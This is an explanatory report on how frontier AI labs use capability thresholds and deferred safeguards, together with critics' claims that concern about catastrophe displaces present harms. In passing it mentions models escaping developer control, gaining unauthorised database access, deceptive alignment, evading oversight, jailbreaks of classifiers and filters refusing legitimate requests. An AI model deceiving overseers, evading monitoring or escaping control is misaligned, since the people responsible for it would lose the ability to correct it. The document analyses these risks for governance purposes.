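# Preparing for future AI risks and mitigating present harms: are safeguards deferred until needed?

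## What it means to prepare for risks that current models do not pose

Companies that develop advanced AI have to deal with harms their products already cause and with harms that more capable products might cause later. The existing harms include deepfake fraud, sexual images made without consent, discriminatory automated decisions and injury to distressed users. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged relatives who went on to kill themselves. Future models might cause far more serious harm, for example by helping a small group build a biological weapon or by irreversibly escaping their developer's control. Since 2023 the leading companies have published plans for such dangers, and most of these plans require the strongest protections only once a model is capable enough to need them. People disagree about whether it is sensible to wait until then.

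### Labs, safeguards and thresholds

A *frontier lab* is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The category has no agreed boundary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no threshold for computing power. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

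*Present harm* means harm that people have already observed from AI systems in use. *Severe harm* is Google DeepMind's term for an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, though the company doesn't set an exact threshold. California lawmakers set one for what they call catastrophic risk. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summarizes it as death or serious injury to about fifty people, or damage above $1 billion, through causes such as expert help with weapons, a cyberattack that the system carries out on its own, or the system's escape from its developer's control.

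A *safeguard*, or mitigation, is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from a model. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry association, describes five kinds. A developer can limit what a model knows, for instance by filtering attack methods out of its training data. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can run a classifier, a separate program that scans questions and answers to flag or block dangerous ones. It can restrict access by checking who users are or releasing the model in stages. And it can help outsiders defend themselves by sharing information and early warnings.

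None of these measures is reliable alone. A model may piece together harmful knowledge from harmless-looking data, and a little further training can restore what a developer removed, so companies use several measures together. They also protect the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who has them can remove the refusals and run the model anywhere.

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For example, in the version of OpenAI's framework reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a model reaches the "High"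 level in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help has to go beyond what that person could get from the tools of 2021.

Once a model crosses that threshold, OpenAI must not release it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The usual options are refusal training, classifiers, monitoring of users and tighter security for the weights. A higher level, "Critical", covers, among other things, a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is developing such a model, whether or not it plans to release it.

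In most companies, the procedure has two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Developers first test whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, they apply safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some also set a lower *alert threshold* to warn them before a model reaches the main one; the size of this buffer varies between companies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

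For a model below the threshold, the company argues that the model is safe because tests show it cannot cause the harm (an *inability argument*). This argument depends on the tests, which will make a model look safer than it is if better prompting or tools would let it do more. METR found commitments to draw out a model's full capabilities in only seven of the twelve frameworks it compared.

### Two ways of handling risk

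For most ordinary harms, companies *observe and mitigate*. They release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and strengthen the safeguards. This works when each failure is small enough to recover from and visible enough to learn from. A scam that gets past a filter hurts its victim, but it also gives the company an example to train against. A pandemic from an engineered pathogen would do too much damage for companies to wait and learn from it, so Google DeepMind and other labs prepare for severe harms before the first incident.

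The World Internet Conference, whose contributors include Alibaba, Huawei and academics from several countries, arrives at a similar division by sorting risks by how urgent they are and by how far the damage could spread and last. It recommends quick containment for frequent but local harms. For risks that need fast intervention and could cause wide damage that is hard to reverse, it wants capability tests before release, thresholds set in advance, and a way to shut the system down. For effects that are also broad but slow, such as those on jobs and schooling, it recommends long-term monitoring and gradual adjustment. The group places risks on both scales by qualitative judgment, without numbers.

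The two approaches also rely on different kinds of evidence. For present harms, researchers can count incidents. The OECD's monitor of media reports, which the World Internet Conference uses, recorded roughly 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025. The 2026 count passed the 2025 total within eight months. These figures reflect press coverage, so harm itself may have grown faster or slower. For catastrophic risks, the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgment.

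Risks can also move from the future group to the present one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes documented cases of models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases, dangers that were hypothetical not long ago. The category of risks that current models do not pose therefore changes over time, and some cyberattack risks no longer belong in it.

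Lawmakers face the same uncertainty as companies. If they act early on weak evidence, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may come too late. Ziosi presents SB 53 as an attempt to ease this *evidence dilemma* by having companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and by giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

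### What a company can defer

A company can "defer" safeguards in at least four ways. It may postpone *research* on a risk, such as studying how a model could help someone make a nerve agent or designing a test for that ability. It may understand the risk but postpone *building* the safeguard. It may have a working safeguard but postpone its *use* on a publicly available model. Or it may postpone the *choice* of safeguard, committing to act when a model reaches the threshold without deciding what it will do.

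These delays have very different consequences. Developers can add an existing, rigorously tested classifier to a model fairly quickly, but they can't do the same with a defence that nobody has researched, however urgent the need. An ordinary reason to hold back a finished safeguard is that vaccine researchers and weapon builders use the same knowledge, so a filter strict enough to stop weapon builders will sometimes obstruct vaccine researchers.

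Anthropic researched and built safeguards against biological weapons well before it used them. The company published the first version of its policy in September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*. By early 2025 it was running trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see how much the model helped novices, and it released that model without its stronger biological protections. It first applied those protections to a public model in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with stronger protections that year because their pre-release tests could no longer rule out that new models might help someone create a biological weapon.

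The building stage is usually hard to date from outside, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives dates for one case. In February 2026, the company wrote that it might in future need to stop attackers more sophisticated than any it could then simulate. It set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get past a model's safeguards, in its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the same work. Anthropic reports that it finished on October 6, 2026. The system is a tool for testing safeguards, and Anthropic assessed it itself, but a company can evidently do this sort of work before the attackers it is preparing for appear.

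Postponing the choice of safeguards is less visible, because the framework can look complete. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme, but did not yet define the corresponding safeguards. One argument for waiting is that the best defence may change before anyone needs it, and Bengio and colleagues find that attack and defence methods change constantly. But waiting leaves less time to build and test safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that they vary considerably in how long they take to implement. Some developers use risk forecasts to plan for this.

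### Who has a framework, and for which harms

Sixteen companies promised frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI among the signatories that had not. IBM and Samsung had published a different kind of document.

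The table lists the harms METR found in each framework. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

| Company | Harms covered, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN; cyber operations; automated AI research |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
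| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Microsoft | CBRN; cyber; advanced autonomy, including AI research |
| Amazon | CBRN; cyber; automated AI research |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| Magic | Cyber; automated AI research; autonomous replication; biological weapons |
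| G42 | Biological threats; cyber |
| Naver | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons |
| NVIDIA | Cyber; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |
| Cohere | Malware; child sexual exploitation; illegal discrimination; insecure code |

Eleven of the twelve cover biological weapons in some form. Only NVIDIA and Cohere list discrimination, and only Cohere lists child sexual exploitation. Fraud, sexual deepfakes of adults and harm to distressed users do not appear in the table. The companies handle these harms through usage rules, ordinary refusal training and moderation. Their most formal promises, which include thresholds and conditions for stopping, mostly concern harms that have not happened yet.

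Some details in METR's comparison are out of date. It quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which has since reached version 3.4. METR also found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, examined nine companies on evidence up to June 2026. Those four and xAI had published or updated frameworks. The Institute told the other four, Z.ai (Zhipu AI's current name), Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, to publish one.

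The Future of Life Institute also grades frameworks and current harms separately, and the two grades can differ. Meta earned a C- for its framework and a D- on current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published framework, earned a C- on current harms. The grades average the opinions of seven reviewers, and the current-harms grade covers military use and watermarking as well as injuries to users, so small differences mean little. Even so, a company's framework is a poor guide to how it treats the people its products affect today.

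Having a framework also does not guarantee that it is a good one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against criteria for sound risk management. In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that companies set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, so two firms worried about the same danger may start protecting against it at different points.

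Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework, which was previously voluntary. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains. OpenAI wrote a new governance framework to fit all three laws. California's requirement, at least, concerns catastrophic risk, so it reinforces the emphasis the companies had already chosen.

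The first dispute is whether preparing for catastrophe displaces work on present harms. Critics make the *distraction argument* that concern about a future disaster diverts attention and resources from people whom AI is hurting now. Testing this argument requires evidence about budgets, research output, laws and public concern. The second dispute is whether deferred safeguards arrive in time. That depends on whether a company can build, test and install a safeguard within the *lead time*, the interval between the first warning that a model will need the safeguard and the moment the model needs it.

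## The companies' case for preparing early and applying safeguards at a threshold

Google DeepMind has explained at length why a company might study a danger years ahead and still leave the matching safeguard off its current models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is the main text. Its thirty authors planned for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they thought it plausible that developers would build such systems by 2030. They call the paper a research agenda with many open problems. Much of it concerns models that act against their developers' wishes, but the case for thresholds is clearest for misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to do harm.

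### Why severe harms need a different method

Shah and colleagues begin by arguing that new technologies change fast and have effects that are hard to forecast, so a safeguard or regulation introduced too early may reduce the benefits without reducing the harm. Their example is airline deregulation, which brought large economic gains without making flying more dangerous. The analogy is loose because deregulation in the United States freed fares and routes but kept the safety rules. It shows that some rules are costly and useless, but not that safety measures are.

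For most risks, they recommend some precautions at the start and expect most of the progress to come from observing harms and mitigating them. The appeal is that safeguards can be precise, because a company that has seen how fraudsters use its model can block those uses without restricting other customers.

This method fails when the first incident would be catastrophic. Shah and colleagues note that Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The scientists could not safely test this, so they had to rule it out by calculation.

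The paper does not set an exact boundary for severe harm. It excludes any harm that happens regularly, such as a fatal crash by a self-driving car, because human drivers cause fatal crashes all the time. It includes the permanent destruction of humanity. The authors think society, not Google DeepMind, should decide about anything in between.

This definition matters for the dispute over present harms because it sorts harms by whether people can survive and learn from the first case, regardless of how much total damage they cause. Fraud with AI tools could cost more over ten years than one severe incident and still count as an ordinary harm.

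### Working on a risk now or deferring it

Precaution runs into the evidence dilemma, and research on future problems may produce defences that prove infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues seek a middle course between acting early and waiting by sorting risks according to how foreseeable they are. In their account, a developer can start research now and build safeguards, or it can defer work on a risk until it knows more about the capabilities behind it. They see advantages in deferral because the worry may prove unfounded, and because a safeguard is much easier to design once researchers know how the dangerous capability arises.

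They choose the first option when they can see how expected improvements in today's kind of AI would produce the capability. This covers help with weapons and cyberattacks, agents that use software tools, and AI systems that do the same sort of AI research people do. They thought cyberattacks might come soon because a model had already found at least one previously unknown flaw in real software.

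They defer three more speculative possibilities: a model that rewrites its own weights, a model whose goals drift as it learns new concepts while working, and superintelligence. Superintelligence means general intelligence far beyond the human level, and it would probably have capabilities that no one has thought of yet. Whether it was wise to defer these possibilities depends partly on how quickly AI has advanced since April 2025.

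The paper defers research only on the remote risks, while the company's safety framework defers using a safeguard, and sometimes choosing one, for risks that its researchers are already studying, such as biological weapons.

### The assumption that progress has no large jumps

Deferring safeguards is safe only if a warning comes before the danger. Shah and colleagues therefore assume *approximate continuity*, meaning that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. If so, a company can extrapolate from current models, prepare for the next few steps and leave anything beyond them for later. Otherwise, it would have to be ready for any capability at any time, which Shah and colleagues consider economically infeasible.

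The companies' approach can work even if AI capabilities don't improve perfectly smoothly, as long as surprises are rare and none takes a model from hopeless to reliable in one step. It can also work if a model leaps ahead in a single skill, because an attacker with one excellent tool usually gets stuck at some other stage of a complicated plan.

The evidence is fairly good for broad averages. The paper cites Owen (2024), who predicted scores on large collections of tests across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) were more accurate, predicting the average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power of the model they were predicting.

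Individual skills are less predictable, and a threshold for weapons or hacking depends on fairly specific skills. Researchers have reported many tasks on which larger models suddenly improve. Most of these gains were no bigger than 50 percentage points, and Shah and colleagues found only a few that went from chance to above 90%. These included GPT-3's gain on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4's on a reasoning test called Hindsight Neglect. Both came with an increase in training computation of roughly ten times or more, and such large increases between models are unusual.

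Some apparent jumps in ability come from how it is measured. If an answer counts only when every part is right, steady improvement can look like sudden success. Shah and colleagues accept this explanation only in part, because in practice people care whether a model can finish the task, and researchers sometimes identify the smoother measure only after they have seen the jump. They also acknowledge that someone outside the company could discover a new way of prompting a public model, which would suddenly give users abilities that nobody had tested.

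The most important limit of the continuity argument is that it relates capabilities to the effort put into them and does not bound how much they can change in a year. If AI systems take over much of AI research, that effort could grow explosively, and capabilities could pass several thresholds in a short time while still following a smooth curve. Shah and colleagues answer that AI will also speed up safety research, because the two kinds of research share many tasks, such as writing experiments and preparing data. They say it is hard to predict which will gain more in the longer term. The argument therefore rests on the hope that safety research will keep up, and critics who think safeguards will come too late focus on this point.

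### Safeguards that can be added at short notice

Because the timing is so uncertain, the paper aims for an "anytime" approach that a company could implement quickly whenever needed. This favours safeguards that fit the way companies already train and run their models, such as refusal training, monitoring, restrictions on who may use a model and protection of its weights.

Other methods might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but it was unclear whether they would be ready in time, so the paper accepts imperfect methods. It still recommends that someone pursue slower research, such as applying formal mathematical proof to AI systems. Making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge is an appealing safeguard, but researchers had not yet managed it, and it might also damage useful abilities.

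If the anytime aim succeeds, a company loses little by leaving a safeguard off a weaker model, because it can switch the safeguard on when a stronger model needs it. It can use forecasts of when a model will cross a threshold to decide when to start preparing. But a company that has chosen classifiers as its defence against biological misuse still has to collect examples, train the classifiers, have people test them with attacks and hire staff to handle the alerts. Shah and colleagues give a good reason to prefer safeguards that can be switched on when needed, but that reason doesn't show whether a particular company will have finished this work in time.

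### The inability argument, step by step

Shah and colleagues build the inability argument in stages. Researchers start with *threat modelling*, working out who might want to cause severe harm, how they might do it and where AI would help. From this, they derive a capability threshold, the level at which access to the model would significantly increase an attacker's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. They then choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. A model might answer multiple-choice questions, attempt parts of a hacking operation as an agent, or give free-form answers for an expert to score. In a *human uplift trial*, researchers measure how much the model helps people with a difficult task. If the model does badly on the chosen tasks, the researchers conclude that it couldn't contribute much to the real attack.

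If a company correctly concludes that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that lack is a very strong kind of safety. A clever prompt that gets past the model's refusals still can't extract an ability the model doesn't have. Theft also matters less, because a thief who strips the refusals from stolen weights still has a model that is no use for an attack requiring that ability.

It is hard to know whether the conclusion is right, and the paper explains why. Thresholds are abstract, so to test whether a model "meaningfully" helps an amateur build a bioweapon, someone has to decide what counts as meaningful and which weapons to include. Researchers also can't run the whole experiment, so they may instead test whether the model helps an amateur pass an exam on making a pathogen. And they can't test continuously, so a model might cross a threshold between rounds of testing. Companies therefore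 leave a safety buffer, which they measure in months or in *effective compute*, an estimate that combines computing power with improvements in training methods.

Attackers may also try harder than testers. Shah and colleagues want testers to try about as hard as a motivated attacker would, using extra training, better prompts and more computing time per answer. They also want tests on versions of the model without refusal training, since a model that declines to answer may look less capable than it is.

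In May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described severe risks from advanced AI as "beyond the reach of present-day models". The April 2025 paper was a little more guarded, citing early evidence that existing models did not meaningfully help anyone cause severe harm. Later that year, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer rely on this argument when it came to biological weapons, and it has become harder to make since then. The AI blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's assessment of its newest model "cannot rule out various thresholds".

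### What an unneeded safeguard costs

Companies have a reason to wait for a threshold before applying safeguards only because safeguards have drawbacks, and different drawbacks affect different people.

Safeguards most obviously burden users, because filters refuse some legitimate requests from biologists and people who defend computer networks. Limiting a model to vetted customers shuts out others who would have used it well. Dragan and colleagues warned that stronger measures could slow innovation and make capabilities less widely available. Shah and colleagues strengthen this point by listing benefits they think are at stake, including faster drug discovery and better schooling in poor countries. They think forgoing such benefits requires significant evidence.

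Developers who build a safeguard early waste that effort if the feared capability never arrives, or arrives in a form the safeguard doesn't fit. A defence built too early may also be badly designed. For example, Shah and colleagues say their safeguards assume that dangerous capabilities will appear in large models that a few companies control. If the danger came instead from combining several components that anyone could rebuild, safeguards on one component would achieve little, because an attacker could make an unprotected copy.

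A company that adds strong protections alone may not stop an attacker, who can turn to a competitor. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, lets the company consider whether another public model has the same capability and weaker safeguards when it judges whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. This reasoning is sound for a single release, which adds little danger if the same help is already available elsewhere. But if every company applied it, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them.

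These drawbacks arise at different stages. Refused requests inconvenience users only once a classifier is running on a public product, so they are a reason to leave a finished safeguard switched off, but not to delay designing and testing it. The companies' only arguments for delaying that earlier work are that the effort might be wasted and the safeguard poorly designed, and both weaken as the capability gets closer and researchers can see what form it will take.

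### Commitments with a condition attached

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, makes the political case for thresholds in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a company commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. If the safeguards are not ready, the company will delay the model.

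Such a rule is appealing because people can agree on it while disagreeing about the future. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help a novice build a weapon gives up little by accepting the rule, since the condition may never be met. For those who expect the capability soon, the rule gets developers to promise safeguards before they have a valuable product they could release only by breaking that promise. Developers also don't have to slow down for a danger that their models don't pose.

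A bargain of this kind depends on the company's willingness to delay. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, committed the company to act if a model passed the warning tests before suitable safeguards were ready. It would pause further deployment or development, or add other measures, such as more precise tests, to make sure that no model crossed a threshold unprotected.

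Version 3.1 does not contain that sentence, but it still requires an internal governance body to find the remaining risk acceptable before release. For misuse, though, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards only when it releases a model outside the company. Internal use and further development can go ahead without them, as long as the company judges that the weights are secure enough.

### The framework from version 1.0 to version 3.1

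The first version came out eleven months before the paper and covered four areas: autonomous action, biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It aimed to test models each time their effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of further training. It hoped to have the system working by early 2025, which it expected to be well before the risks became real.

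That version also sketched four levels of safeguards in advance. At the first level, every model received ordinary safety training and filters against general misuse. The second added measures against the specific dangerous capability. At the third, the company would release a model only after a *red team*, people paid to attack it, had shown that the safeguards met a set target. The fourth required high confidence that no one could access the capability at all, which the company admitted nobody yet knew how to achieve.

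Version 2.0 followed in February 2025. It added *deceptive alignment*, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to obey, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI governance documents. By version 3.0, in September 2025, the company also had a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

The later versions replace the ladder of deployment safeguards with a procedure. The company develops safeguards for the capability in question, tests them, estimates the remaining risk and submits the result for review. It explains in version 3.1 that it can't always anticipate which measures will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose specific measures when a model reaches the threshold, based on the threats at that time. This approach follows from the paper's view that safeguards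 are easier to design once the capability is known. It also means outsiders can't check beforehand whether the company has a suitable safeguard ready.

If the assessment finds that a model has reached none of the thresholds, Google DeepMind considers the model's risk acceptable for further development and release, because the model should not be able to contribute substantially to the harms in question. A footnote in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains that models below the thresholds still get safeguards for a range of other risks. In its announcement of that version, Google DeepMind (2025) added that it continues to apply some measures before a model reaches a critical level. Neither document commits the company to any particular early measure.

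The main addition in version 3.1 is the *Tracked Capability Level*, which covers risks of significant but not severe harm. The company had long used alert thresholds, which serve a different purpose.

| Level | What it marks | What Google DeepMind does when a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | The model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment | Estimates how close the model is and writes a response plan; this usually adds safeguards, but may only move the alert threshold if the danger is still distant |
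| Tracked Capability Level | The model could contribute to significant harm | Assesses the remaining risk and applies safeguards in proportion |
| Critical Capability Level | The model could contribute to severe harm | Applies safeguards, and makes a documented argument that they are sufficient before general release |

The company has set two tracked levels so far. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on a smaller scale than those at the critical level. The other applies when a model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. At that point the company periodically reviews the risk, including the risk from using the model internally.

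This partly answers the complaint that the framework ignores everything short of catastrophe. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomes the change because earlier versions tied safeguards mainly to severe harm. But the analyst objects that Google DeepMind doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, which is the only difference between its two thresholds for weapons. The analyst also finds the definition of the second tracked level vague, and notes that it doesn't specify which tests would show that a model has reached it. This gives the company's own assessors a great deal of discretion. They have already begun to use the new levels, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes separate assessments against critical and tracked levels for weapons and for loss of control.

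### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic reason the same way

OpenAI and Anthropic use the same basic structure of tests, thresholds and stronger protection. METR found that both companies, like Google DeepMind, commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities when they test it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ over when safeguards must start. OpenAI's "High" level works much like a critical level at Google DeepMind, but OpenAI's "Critical" level requires safeguards even during development. That makes sense if a model could do harm while still inside the company, through theft, misuse by staff or its own actions. During development, Google DeepMind relies mainly on securing the model's weights, and it considers its existing background checks and access controls enough to deal with misuse by insiders.

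Anthropic has gone further by setting a date for preparation. Its goal of having a method for finding jailbreaks in its own classifiers by January 2027 is close to the anytime idea, except that the deadline let outsiders see whether the company had met the goal. Outsiders can learn from Google DeepMind's thresholds when a safeguard must work, but not when the company will start building it.

Under a strict reading of the inability argument, a developer whose tests are inconclusive has lost its reason for releasing a model without safeguards, because it can't show that the model is incapable. All three companies acted on that reading in 2025, when they applied safeguards against biological weapons without waiting for proof that a model had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind has written the same standard into its new tracked level for loss of control. Its general rule for misuse is looser,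 because it depends on whether the assessment "indicates" that a model has reached a level, and the company doesn't specify how much doubt that allows.

### Harms that the argument leaves to other policies

None of these documents denies that AI is already causing harm. Shah and colleagues write that most publicly known misuse involves manipulating information, such as deepfakes that flatter political candidates and scam calls that imitate real people. They cite software that disproportionately rejected loan applications from minority groups, and reports that government-linked hackers use AI in their operations. They also mention the worry that AI companions draw people away from real relationships.

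The authors address only severe risks, "even though other risks are also important". They doubt that any single technical solution exists for harms that come from the way society is organised, with no one person or model at fault, and they leave those harms to future work.

Google DeepMind makes the same division in its framework, stating that the framework complements Google's other responsibility and safety practices, which deal with other risks under the company's AI Principles. Those practices also include some conditions for release. thezvi quotes the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon as saying that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which did not reassure him.

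The division holds up as an argument about method. But Shah and colleagues' defense of observing and mitigating assumes that developers will adopt stricter measures once they observe harm. A company that uses this reasoning to delay safeguards against future dangers is therefore also committed to acting promptly on the harms its users already report.

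## The case that concern about future catastrophe displaces present harms

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and executives of AI companies signed it. Critics soon replied that such warnings distract from present harms, and they have repeated the argument whenever the warnings return. The latest round began in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* recounts.

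Critics argue that people being harmed today get less help because lawmakers, journalists and companies are busy with a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If they are right, preparing for catastrophe has a downside that Google DeepMind's researchers left out when they counted refused requests, slower innovation and wasted engineering.

### The critics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, has made this argument since 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), summarises her early remarks. She saw talk of an existential threat as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies, and she doubted the credibility of those who had switched from praising AI to warning about it.

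She was more specific in October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses the heads of SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Anthropic of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She says they lobby for self-regulation so that courts won't hold them liable under existing laws.

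Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in April 2024 that it was "very unlikely and speculative" that AI would escape control and destroy humanity. She said that putting all the focus on this idea "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to concentrate on known problems, such as amplified misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy.

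"Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," said a June 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, quoted in Price and Connelly's reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023). The editors argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. They also thought it let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that companies also use such talk to look safety-minded, and that politicians use it to cover their own failures on present problems.

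Some recent critics accept more of AI's dangers. In 2026, Breakthrough Journal published an essay by two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe. They agree that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with AI, but they think talk of extinction has "diverted time and attention" from such misuse. Their example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that set nuclear war aside as a route to extinction because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, even though hundreds of millions of people might die. Their complaint applies to the use of extinction as a standard, but hardly to the companies' safety frameworks, which mostly test for the weapons and hacking skills that the two writers want people to study.

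The dispute about attention rests on a dispute about probability. Mitchell thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, so she considers almost any attention to it too much. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) and objects only that artificial general intelligence gets "outsized attention" while existing models urgently need governing. Price and Connelly object in *Nature and the Machines* that an influential journal should consider the consequences of being wrong, and that Nature's editors had not. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten won't call it a distraction, even if concern about it takes money and attention from other causes. But both sides could still agree on whether it does.

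### How a warning could lead to neglect

Companies set the agenda when reporters and officials treat the people who build AI as the authorities on its dangers. The linguist Emily Bender complains in Prospect that the news media believe insiders too readily, whether they promise utopia or doom, while ignoring critics or treating them separately as sceptics. The science writer Philip Ball similarly notes in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that when Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic engineer, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, no one seemed curious how he had reached the number.

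The same resentment appeared in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, left Google to warn about the technology. Asked about Gebru, he told CNN that her concerns were less "existential" than his. A coalition letter published by Free Press the following week rejected the premise that only wealthy white men get to decide what counts as an existential threat. It noted that policymakers and technology executives were asking Hinton for meetings. Critics see this as a direct loss because officials have limited time for meetings.

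Warnings about AI can also serve as advertising for it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023 that "doomsaying is great marketing". Businesses that hear AI could end civilisation also hear that they will fall behind without it, and governments hear that they must not let China develop it first. Bender has joked that companies use the term AI to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). This marketing increases present harm only if customers buy unreliable systems and use them on people, or if governments relax the rules.

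Concern about future catastrophe can also displace present harms more directly, through legislation. If a legal duty begins only when a model acquires some future ability, it requires nothing of companies until then and does not help people harmed by today's models. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* adds that longer-range forecasts involve more unknowns, which makes them impractical to plan around. Brookings argued in 2025 that limited resources should go mainly to more urgent risks. It also welcomed policymakers' shift away from existential risks at that year's Paris summit, which suggests that political interest in those risks can fade as well as grow.

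Finally, a company that appears to take future risks seriously may face less scrutiny over present harms. Calo thinks it takes far less sacrifice to call attention to a hypothetical threat than to fix bias, surveillance, job losses and energy use. He expected work on extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. Fixing present harms would take staff and money, and investors had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off people who worked on privacy, security and ethics. Companies have since done more than he expected, including running trials with human participants and building classifiers against biological weapons, though he could fairly answer that these measures still cost little compared with fixing the harms on his list.

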